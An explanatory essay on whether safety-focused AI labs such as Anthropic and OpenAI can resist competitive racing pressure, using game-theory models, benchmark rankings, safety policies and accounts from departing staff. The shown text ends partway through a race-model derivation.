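# Can a mission-driven AI lab resist racing pressure, and should there be one AGI project or many?

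## Mission-driven labs and the race they are in

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems began by promising to make the technology safe or to ensure that everyone benefited from it. They now compete for customers, staff and computing power with one another and with firms that promised less. People who study the industry disagree about whether such a company can keep its promise if doing so means falling behind competitors, and about whether the world would be safer with many such companies, a few, or a single project.

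The labs are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". There is no agreed test for either definition. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that in November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" here means far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The lack of an agreed test matters because a promise to take special care near AGI depends on somebody deciding that AGI is near.

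### Who is in the race

A frontier lab is a company developing AI models that are among the best in the world. A mission-driven lab is a frontier lab whose founding documents or leaders put safe or beneficial AI ahead of profit. Four companies have claimed such a mission, though some fit the definition better than others.

The oldest of the four labs is DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and Google DeepMind now describes its mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". It fits the term "mission-driven" least well of the four because it is one division of a company whose shareholders expect a profit. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, said they would advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and in its 2018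 charter OpenAI also expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A group of former OpenAI employees led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021, with the stated purpose of "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, launched Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024 and announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

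None of these phrases commits a lab to any particular pace. A manager who believes that AI will cure diseases can read "benefit humanity" as a reason to hurry. Some of the labs also adopted unusual ownership structures and written safety policies.

The testing company Artificial Analysis compares which labs are ahead by running the same tests on every lab's models and combining the results into a single Intelligence Index. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in late October, office-style knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each count for a quarter. About 60% of the index is based on questions or answers that are not public, which makes it harder for a lab to train a model specifically to score well.

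Anthropic's newest model leads the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with 62. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it five points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which has 57. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

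All three leaders are companies that claimed a mission. At the end of 2026, each has most to fear from the other two, rather than from the reckless outsiders that a careful lab is usually pictured as racing. The outsiders are some way behind. When Artificial Analysis published the new index on 27 October, the top score was 58, and the best model from a developer that publishes its models' weights (the numbers a model consists of, which let anyone run it) scored 46. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, which had not yet released its weights. Safe Superintelligence is not among the sixteen developers that Artificial Analysis charts beside Claude Fable 5.2, so we can't tell from the index how it compares.

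These rankings call for some caution, because the index covers only models that outside testers can access, and a lab may have a better one in-house. The choice of tests also matters a good deal, since the October revision widened the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model from three points to twelve. A second index, from the research group Epoch AI, had a different leader a little earlier in the autumn. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering alone, Anthropic's model was ahead by three points. It is safer to say that the three labs are close than to name a leader.

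The labs also change places quickly. On 27 October, Google's best model scored 50 on the index, eight points behind the leader. Three weeks later its best model scored 61, after Google had released four models in seven weeks. Earlier in the year, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. By 17 July, OpenAI had a model within one point of it and Moonshot had one within three, each at roughly a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

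### What it means to cut a corner

Cutting safety corners means shortening or skipping tests, safeguards, security or research that the lab itself thinks are needed. The clearest example is testing before release, when staff and outside experts try to find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, break into computers or deceive its users. A lab can give them six weeks to do this or only one. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI had replaced it by 17 November, 75 days later. An extra month of testing would have cut its time as OpenAI's top model by two fifths.

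Safeguards also make a model less useful to some customers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it wrote that people could misuse the model's skills, in cybersecurity for example, if it were released without protections, so it added safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Any such filter will catch some honest customers, who then get a worse answer than they paid for. Loosening the filter would please them but would also let through more harmful requests.

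Security and research are harder for outsiders to see. A lab can make its model weights difficult to steal by limiting which employees can access them and which machines can store them, but each limit slows the engineers down. Computing power is scarce, so the chips that a safety team uses to study why models misbehave aren't available to train the next model.

This definition depends on what the lab itself thinks is needed. A company that honestly believes one week of testing is enough has not cut corners, though its judgement may be wrong. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell from a release date whether a lab was careful, because they would need to know what its staff had asked for.

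### The two-lab game

Economists and AI researchers often explain the pressure to cut corners with the prisoner's dilemma, a game about two suspects held in separate cells. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform, even though both would do better if both kept quiet.

Suppose two equally good labs, A and B, share a market worth 10 points. If they behave alike, each gets 5. If only one cuts corners, it ships sooner and takes 8, leaving 2 for the other. Cutting corners also causes accidents, which hurt the whole industry through lawsuits, lost trust and hasty regulation. Suppose each lab that cuts corners lowers both labs' scores by 2 points. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

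| | Lab B is careful | Lab B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **Lab A cuts corners** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 5 points by being careful and 6 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting corners too. A therefore gains one point by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both labs cut corners and get 1 point each, when they could have had 5 each if both had been careful.

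The bottom-right cell is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If one lab alone became careful, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. The top-left cell is better for both labs, but it isn't an equilibrium, because either lab could gain a point by switching alone. Even two labs full of worried people, none of them greedy or careless, would end up in the bottom-right cell if these were their payoffs.

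An externality is an effect of a choice on someone who had no part in making it. When A alone cuts corners, A gains 1 point and B loses 5. B loses 3 of those points because sales move to A, and the other 2 are its share of the damage from accidents A causes. Those 2 points play no part in A's decision. They are the hazard externality, the danger from a lab's speed that falls on others. The table greatly understates this externality because it leaves out harm to the public.

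*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey, describes the same mechanism without the numbers. A company that reduces safety testing improves its expected position and worsens its competitors'. The competitors match the reduction, and every company ends up spending less on safety than it would like, while their relative positions hardly change. This is called a race dynamic, in which each lab's fear of falling behind pushes all of them to go faster than they would choose together. The survey also describes free-riding, in which each company gains when its rivals invest in safety and would rather leave that investment to them.

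Drug companies also race one another to market, yet as Grey and Segerie point out, they seldom race to the bottom on safety. Regulators refuse drugs without proper trials, courts award heavy damages, and doctors and insurers prefer medicines with a track record. These institutions penalize cutting corners. In the table, any penalty above 1 point would make care the better choice for each lab, whatever the other did. Grey and Segerie judged in 2025 that AI had few such safeguards.

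### What the table leaves out

The 2 points of damage stand for accidents that a company survives, but the founders of these labs worry most about an accident that nobody survives, including the winner. If we replace the 2 points with a small chance of a catastrophe in which each lab loses 100 points, a 1% chance means an average loss of 1 point, and a 5% chance means an average loss of 5. Cutting corners still wins a lab 3 points of market, so the lab gains on average if it puts the added risk below 3%. Leaders who put the risk above 3% have a selfish reason to be careful, even with no regulator and no agreement. But labs may estimate the risk differently, and the least frightened one goes ahead. The 3% threshold also isn't safe for anyone else. A lab that accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe for a larger share of the market is acting sensibly in its own interest, but the trade is terrible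 for everyone else.

The table also treats the two labs as exactly level, which real labs seldom are. A lab can spend three months on extra tests and still come first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is a week ahead. Current leads look closer to a week than a year. The leader on the Artificial Analysis index is three points ahead, and the top score rose by seven points in about three weeks. A lab that is far behind is harder to predict, because it may see no point in hurrying or may gamble on a shortcut. Formal models of AI races describe how such leads change behaviour.

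Finally, the table describes a single choice, but labs release models every few weeks and watch each other do it. Suppose each lab stays careful until the other cuts corners, then cuts corners in every later round. The first lab to cut corners gains 1 point in that round (6 instead of 5) and loses 4 points in every later round (1 instead of 5). If a lab values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to 4*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 whenever *d* is one fifth or more. On these numbers, even a rather impatient lab should stay careful.

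This result is encouraging, but it depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. First, each lab must be able to see whether the other cheated, and most corner-cutting is invisible from outside. Grey and Segerie argue for this sort of reason that even a well-meaning company cannot credibly promise to keep its standards unless someone else enforces them. Second, the game must have no obvious last round. If a lab's leaders believe that the first company to reach AGI will win everything, the next release may be the last that matters to them, and the threat of future punishment will deter them less.

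### Two questions that depend on each other

Unlike the players in the table, a mission-driven lab says it counts harm to the public among its own losses. If it means this, being careful may be its best choice even when a rival cuts corners. It then gets the 0 in the corner of the table, and the rival still releases its model. So one question is whether a lab can practise unilateral restraint, slowing or stopping while its rivals are free to continue, without losing the money, staff and influence that made its restraint useful.

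The other question is how many AGI projects there should be. Parallel projects are independent efforts to build AGI at the same time. Centralisation means merging them into one national or international project.

The more labs there are, the less likely it is that all of them will resist the temptation to cut corners. Suppose each lab has a 90% chance of resisting, independently of the others. The chance that all of them resist is 81% with two labs and 53% with six. The true figure for six is probably lower, because a lab that sees a rival give way is more likely to do the same. A single project has no rival to fear, but it also has no competitor to expose its mistakes or offer a different design if its own turns out to be flawed.

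Whether a lab can resist racing pressure also affects the case for having one AGI project or many. Someone who thinks a careful lab can keep its standards among half a dozen competitors has less reason to want them merged, since merging would lose whatever safety comes from variety. But anyone who expects competition to erode every lab's standards has to look for either fewer competitors or a rule that binds them all.

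## The case that a safety-focused lab can hold back

Anthropic and OpenAI have given similar public explanations for building a technology they consider dangerous. They argue that somebody will build AGI whatever any one worried company does, and that a careful lab among the leaders can study the most capable models, set norms for the industry and inform the law in ways an outsider can't. In their view, such a lab must succeed commercially to stay among the leaders, but it will hold back when it matters, and the good it does outweighs the danger it adds by speeding up the race.

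### Would somebody else build it?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, yet training one still cost far less than building the Hubble telescope, so there was plenty of room for that growth to continue. If progress comes from a known method and a lot of money, other companies would still have both if one company stayed out.

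Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". He applies the same reasoning to countries, arguing that even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, and that nobody has a way to stop them.

The method of scaling up AI models was not always widely known, though. According to Anthropic, members of its founding team worked out scaling laws for AI in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3, the OpenAI model that showed how far the approach could go. Google had invented the type of network that GPT-3 used, but it didn't fully commit to such models until OpenAI's ChatGPT alarmed its executives in late 2022. Critics conclude that some of the people who call the race inevitable did much to start it.

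That is a fair complaint about 2019 and 2020, but it doesn't settle what a lab should do now. Many companies know the recipe, and they would still know it if one lab closed tomorrow. The claim that someone else will build AGI is therefore much stronger today than when Anthropic's founders first relied on it. Even so, the other companies might take somewhat longer without that lab. If its departure would delay AGI by six months, losing those six months counts against staying.

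### What a lab can do from the frontier

Anthropic builds frontier models mainly because it needs them for safety research. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers can't observe them without such a system. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In Constitutional AI, for example, Anthropic trains a model to follow a written set of principles, partly by having the model judge its own answers, which a weak model does poorly. If a future model turns out to be very dangerous, somebody will also have to demonstrate this to governments, which is hard to do without the model.

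Outsiders can do part of this work by studying open-weight models, though these trail the best closed ones, or by asking labs for access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. If other labs do the same, more researchers will be able to examine the most capable systems without working for a company that sells them, which will weaken this reason for joining the race.

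A frontier lab can also tell lawmakers what is practical. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to be open about their safety practices. A company that already publishes its safety procedures can credibly testify that doing so is affordable, though legislators also have reason to be wary. Amodei says Anthropic asked only for transparency at first because the risks were still too vague for stricter rules to target, but a company with products to sell would have preferred light rules anyway. In the June essay he asked for more, including mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models.

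Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gives a similar list in an October 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He says a frontier company can develop cheap safety measures that other companies might adopt, try out policies that regulators could later impose on everyone, and collect data on what advanced AI can do. A lab could do all of this while in second or third place.

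### Paying for a place at the frontier

Even a lab in third place needs a lot of money. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", and it expected to need substantial resources. Investors can fund a lab for a while, but they eventually expect it to sell something. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, then began to release Claude once the publicly available models had nearly caught up.

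Amodei presents commercial success as part of the plan, because a lab that was careful and went bankrupt would persuade nobody to copy it. But commercial success also gives the lab a reason to race. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement, the researcher Andy Matuschak objected that the company had said nothing about incentives, even though its founders, funders and employees would all gain enormously from going faster. If they claimed that they would resist, he wrote, they needed to explain at length why anyone should expect it.

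### What might make a lab hold back

A safety-focused lab can hold back partly because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. Many researchers at a mission-driven lab joined because of the mission. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for instance, left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. Managers who skip tests that such people think necessary risk losing them, as OpenAI lost the group that founded Anthropic.

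The threat of resignation has limits. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reported in September that a researcher had quit Anthropic, alarmed by what he had seen there over three years. A resignation like this may warn the public, but it restrains a lab only if managers fear it beforehand. Afterwards, the remaining staff are on average less worried than the staff were before. Ambitious researchers can also discourage a lab from slowing down. Karnofsky thinks rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, partly because people who want to work at the frontier would then apply to them instead.

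Customers are a second possible source of restraint, because they pay for models that work reliably. According to TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic*, a summary of a talk by Anthropic's co-founders, the co-founders have argued that customers don't want a model that makes things up or that users can easily trick into breaking its rules. On this view, safety research improves the product. *Core views* also suggests that if safety research makes models more valuable to users, developers will have a reason to invest in it.

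This works best for faults that customers notice. A bank will pay for an assistant that doesn't leak its records, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger design a virus. Grey and Segerie add that customers struggle to judge an AI system's safety and may choose on features and performance instead. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that labs have some profit motive for safety if the market or regulators demand it, but warns that fierce competition may distort this incentive.

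A lab's reputation can matter to people who never test its models. Some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest in early 2026, when OpenAI signed a deal with the US Department of War after Anthropic had refused the government unrestricted military use of its models (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). But those users were reacting to a public event, and the shortening of a safety test seldom becomes public. A written promise helps, because critics can compare it with what the lab does. Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, argues that this promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation.

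A lab that is far enough ahead can take its time. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence for this. People played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If labs behave in the same way, a careful lab that pulls ahead will find it easier to be careful, but the labs behind it will become more reckless.

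Amodei also hopes for a lead, but he means one held by democracies over authoritarian states. He argues that denying those states advanced chips would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. That doesn't help Anthropic against OpenAI or Google, which can buy the same chips. He wants common legal rules to govern the race among companies in the democracies. None of those companies currently has much of a lead over the others.

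The last restraint is fear. In the two-lab game, leaders who thought the risk of catastrophe was high enough had a selfish reason to be careful. Amodei writes that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept "quite significant costs". Fear has a major advantage over the other restraints because it works even when outsiders can't see what a lab does. A frightened chief executive will order the extra month of tests even if no customer or journalist would ever know the lab had skipped it.

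But a leader who believes that careless AGI could kill everyone, and that a rival lab is careless, has a powerful reason to build AGI first. Fear of careless AGI can lead a lab to run more tests or fewer, depending on whether its leader worries more about the lab's own haste or a rival's victory.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's charter commits the company "to stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

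The promise is meant for the end of the race, when a lab that expects the winner to take everything has the most reason to cut corners. A leader that trusts its closest rival to stop can spend a few more months testing, with help from the rival's staff and computers. But the promise could also encourage labs to hurry earlier on, because a lab that gets ahead wins its rival's help as well as the race. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cites the promise, along with the company's cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

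OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, whether it is ahead, and how likely it is to succeed. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that if scaling laws held for another year or two, the likely result would be a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI that could do the work of a great many leading experts. That is close to the trigger in OpenAI's charter, although he was describing the whole field, not just Anthropic. OpenAI kept competing, and it could say in good faith that the clause didn't apply, because the leading labs are so close together that none is clearly about to build AGI first.

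In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles*, without the promise in its 2018 charter. In it, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had two public documents that differed on what it would do. The newer wording is weaker, since OpenAI could collaborate for a while and then resume the race. But it may suit the present better, because several closely matched labs could pause together without first agreeing which of them deserved to win.

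### Do rivals copy safety practices?

Even if no lab ever steps aside, a careful lab that succeeds might make its rivals compete on safety. Amodei hopes for this and calls it a "race to the top." Suppose a lab adds a safeguard and its sales keep growing. Rivals can no longer say that the safeguard is unaffordable, and their own employees, customers and regulators will start to ask why they don't have it.

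The best-documented case is the written safety policy. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic's February 2026 review of the results. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic since 2023. California, New York and the European Union have since required frontier developers to publish such policies.

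It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic caused, because the company was assessing its own influence and governments were pressing for the same thing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had signed but still published no policy, including the French lab Mistral AI and the Chinese lab Zhipu AI.

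Publishing a policy is also easy, and policies vary a good deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies and found that the typical company fell short of the best practice any company had shown. In risk governance, which includes who is responsible for a decision, the study suggests that good practices already exist but many companies haven't adopted them. Some companies may be more or less careful in private than their published policies suggest.

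A better test is whether rivals copied a safety measure that costs money. Since May 2025 Anthropic has run classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block material that could help someone make a biological weapon. On some models they account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Anthropic and Amodei both report that some other companies have added similar classifiers, but not all have. Amodei worries that companies might later remove them to save money, and compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma that no company can solve alone. So even the leading advocate of the race to the top doesn't expect copying to last without help from the law.

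Karnofsky's answer, as summarized by his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, is that a lab can get large safety benefits for a very small "tax" if it chooses its measures well, and that other companies will then adopt them. The classifiers fit this description. Nothing in the record so far suggests that rivals would copy a measure that halved their revenue or delayed them by six months.

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is more effective, provided that the cost is similar.

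### Does joining the race do more harm than good?

In 2023 Anthropic admitted that safety research on frontier models could speed up the release of dangerous technology. Its main precaution was not to publish most of its capabilities research, the work that makes models better at tasks in general. Secrecy can keep rivals from copying a method, but they can still see a successful product and hurry to match it. By June 2026 Scientific American was describing Anthropic as one of the fastest-moving companies at the frontier, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, an article about the company's call for labs to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

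Some arithmetic helps show how much the careful lab can speed up the race before the argument for entering it fails. Suppose that if the careful lab stays out, whichever lab builds AGI first has a probability *r* of causing a catastrophe. The careful lab would have a lower probability, *c*, and a chance *q* of building AGI first. Its entry also makes every lab hurry, which adds *d* to the risk no matter who wins.

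Risk if the careful lab stays out: *r*

Risk if it enters: *qc* + (1 − *q*)*r* + *d*

Entry lowers the risk when *q*(*r* − *c*) is greater than *d*. For example, if *q* = 0.25, *r* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.10, the risk is 30% if the careful lab stays out. If it enters, there is a one-in-four chance of a 10% risk and a three-in-four chance of a 30% risk, which averages 25%. That is a reduction of 5 percentage points, so entry helps only if *d*, the risk added by the extra hurry, is below 5 points. The overall risk would fall by 2 points if hurry added 3, and rise by 3 points if it added 8.

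All these numbers are illustrative. We can guess at *q* from how the labs compare now. Nobody can measure *r* or *c*, because nobody has built AGI and there are no past catastrophes to count. Measuring *d* would mean comparing this world with one in which the careful lab never existed.

The answer depends heavily on whether the lab stays careful. If commercial pressure lowers *c* to 0.25, the benefit shrinks from 5 points to 1.25. If the lab becomes as careless as everyone else, the benefit is zero, and any increase in speed makes its entry a mistake.

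The formula also leaves out the race to the top, in which rivals copy the lab's good practices. If copying lowers the rivals' risk by *s*, entry helps when *q*(*r* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*s* is greater than *d*. A 4-point fall in the rivals' risk would add 3 points to the benefit, so entry would help as long as *d* was below 8 points. Even a lab with no chance of winning would do some good if *s* were larger than *d*.

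There is some theoretical reason to think *d* is above zero. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize and share the danger of a catastrophe. Each lab weighs only its own share of the danger its speed creates, which is a third if there are three equal labs and a quarter if there are four. Adding a lab therefore makes each one more willing to race. Gan assumes that every lab puts the same fixed effort into safety, so the model covers the harm an extra competitor does but not the good an unusually careful one does. It doesn't show whether *d* is 1 point or 10 for a real company.

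Karnofsky's view of the industry implies that *d* is small. He argues that too many people in AI don't believe in the risks and don't want to slow down, so they would go just as fast without Anthropic. This is in slight tension with the race to the top, which requires the same people to pay attention to what Anthropic does. Both claims could be true if rivals copy only the cheap safeguards. But then the careful lab has the least influence over the most expensive decisions, such as whether to delay a model.

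A more general objection is that "someone worse would do it" can excuse almost anything, including selling weapons to a dictator. Defenders can reply that the formula rules out most such cases, because an arms dealer whose weapons kill as many people as a competitor's makes nothing safer by entering the trade. A lab has to be safer than the one it displaces, by enough to make up for the extra competition.

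But the founders who apply this test are judging themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence each joined a race that another mission-driven lab had already entered. Suppose the risk starts at 30%, and three groups of founders each expect to lower it by 5 points by being more careful and raise it by 4 through extra competition. Each group thinks it is making the world a point safer. If all three are in fact no more careful than anyone else, together they raise the risk to 42%.

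## The case that competition wears restraint down

The argument for joining the race holds only while the careful lab stays careful. Critics who have worked at these labs often accept that the founders meant what they said, but argue that competition gradually changes how a well-meaning company acts. There is a prize for reaching AGI first, other people bear much of the risk of hurrying, and money and staff tend to follow whichever lab is winning. Each exception to a safety rule looks small at the time, and a lab can justify nearly all of them by reasoning that a worse rival would otherwise win.

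### What departing staff have said

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources, but Leike said it had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare. OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as its leaders left. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by late August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

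A lab's next product has an advantage in getting chips because it has a launch date and waiting customers, which a study of how to control some future system lacks. Managers can give the study too few chips week after week without ever deciding that it doesn't matter.

Leike faulted OpenAI's priorities, but people who left Anthropic more recently describe a company that has the right worries and races anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no rival to act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In his view, both companies care more about beating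 each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

Two people who still work at Anthropic backed parts of this account. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that more senior employees are more worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In the two-lab game, a leader had a selfish reason to be careful if cutting corners added more than 3 points of risk. Hubinger's figure covers the danger from all AI, so it doesn't measure how much one lab's haste adds. Still, if fear were enough to slow a company down, Anthropic should be among the slowest, given how worried its senior staff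 are.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026. In a farewell letter, Sharma complained that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

People who resign over safety are the most troubled, and those who stay have salaries and shares that depend on the company, so neither group is neutral. But Coxon and Marks gave nearly the same explanation of why the work goes on, even though they made opposite choices about staying. Their statements are better evidence about motives than about whether a lab skipped a particular test.

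### The worse rival

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in late summer 2026, has described how this motive works. If employees believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead becomes an altruistic goal, and a safety rule that endangers the lead looks like a danger to the world. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) recalls growing disturbed at how strong a case Anthropic seemed to need before it would risk falling behind.

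According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI, as something to push for. Zarkesh also counts two policy changes as concessions to competition. Anthropic ended its promise to pause alone, and it reversed a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't keep a customer's conversations.

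Small concessions add up. Suppose a lab makes ten exceptions, each removing 5% of its remaining precautions. No single exception would alarm anyone, but the lab ends up with about 60% of its original precautions. New employees may not notice, because they compare each change with last year's rules rather than the founders'.

A lab may have good reason to change a policy, such as finding that a rule was badly designed, or that it was burdensome and protected nobody. But a company under pressure will find good arguments of this sort whether or not they are the real reason. Zarkesh suspects that even Anthropic would struggle to separate its objections to a proposed rule from its interest in staying ahead.

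The same pressure can distort what a lab believes about its rivals. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by its distrust of the other leading companies, so anyone there who comes to trust OpenAI more has to think less of their own work. Zarkesh found this painful and didn't recognise the full extent of the motivated reasoning until after leaving. This is one person's account, but any lab that calls itself the responsible one would have the same incentive.

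Countries can make the same mistake. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should not provoke a race by acting as if China were.

### Investors and staff

In October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the company has about $131 billion in hand and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, though Mowshowitz still didn't consider it a good quarter. At that rate, the cash equals about two years of revenue and the commitments equal about twelve. Anthropic has room for a short pause, but it has bet on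 years of very fast growth.

He also reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement, and that it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities unilaterally. Lawyers list possible risks in such documents as a matter of course, so some of this is routine. But a chief executive who later slowed down would be doing something the company had told its shareholders would make it lose to its rivals.

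Investors can also punish caution in advance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this obligation could lead some investors to discount its shares, which would make it more expensive to raise money for chips. The stock market listing also became a race, and the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that some analysts thought being first could be decisive because investors might not have the appetite for two such offerings at once.

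The evidence on staff is more mixed. Karnofsky expects ambitious researchers to prefer a faster lab, but when Leike and Schulman left OpenAI in 2024, both went to Anthropic, which had the stronger reputation for safety. Anthropic was also close to the frontier, so they didn't have to choose between careful work and the best models. Researchers at a lab that fell a year behind would have to make that choice.

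### A race between two teams

Staff accounts can describe these pressures but not measure them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first mathematical models of the problem.

Each team in the model has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*. It chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capability mostly decides the race if *µ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking risks if *µ* is small.

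A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how capable either of them is, and both have chosen safety *s*. One considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Three things follow:

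- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Taking a win from the rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/2.
- The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1.

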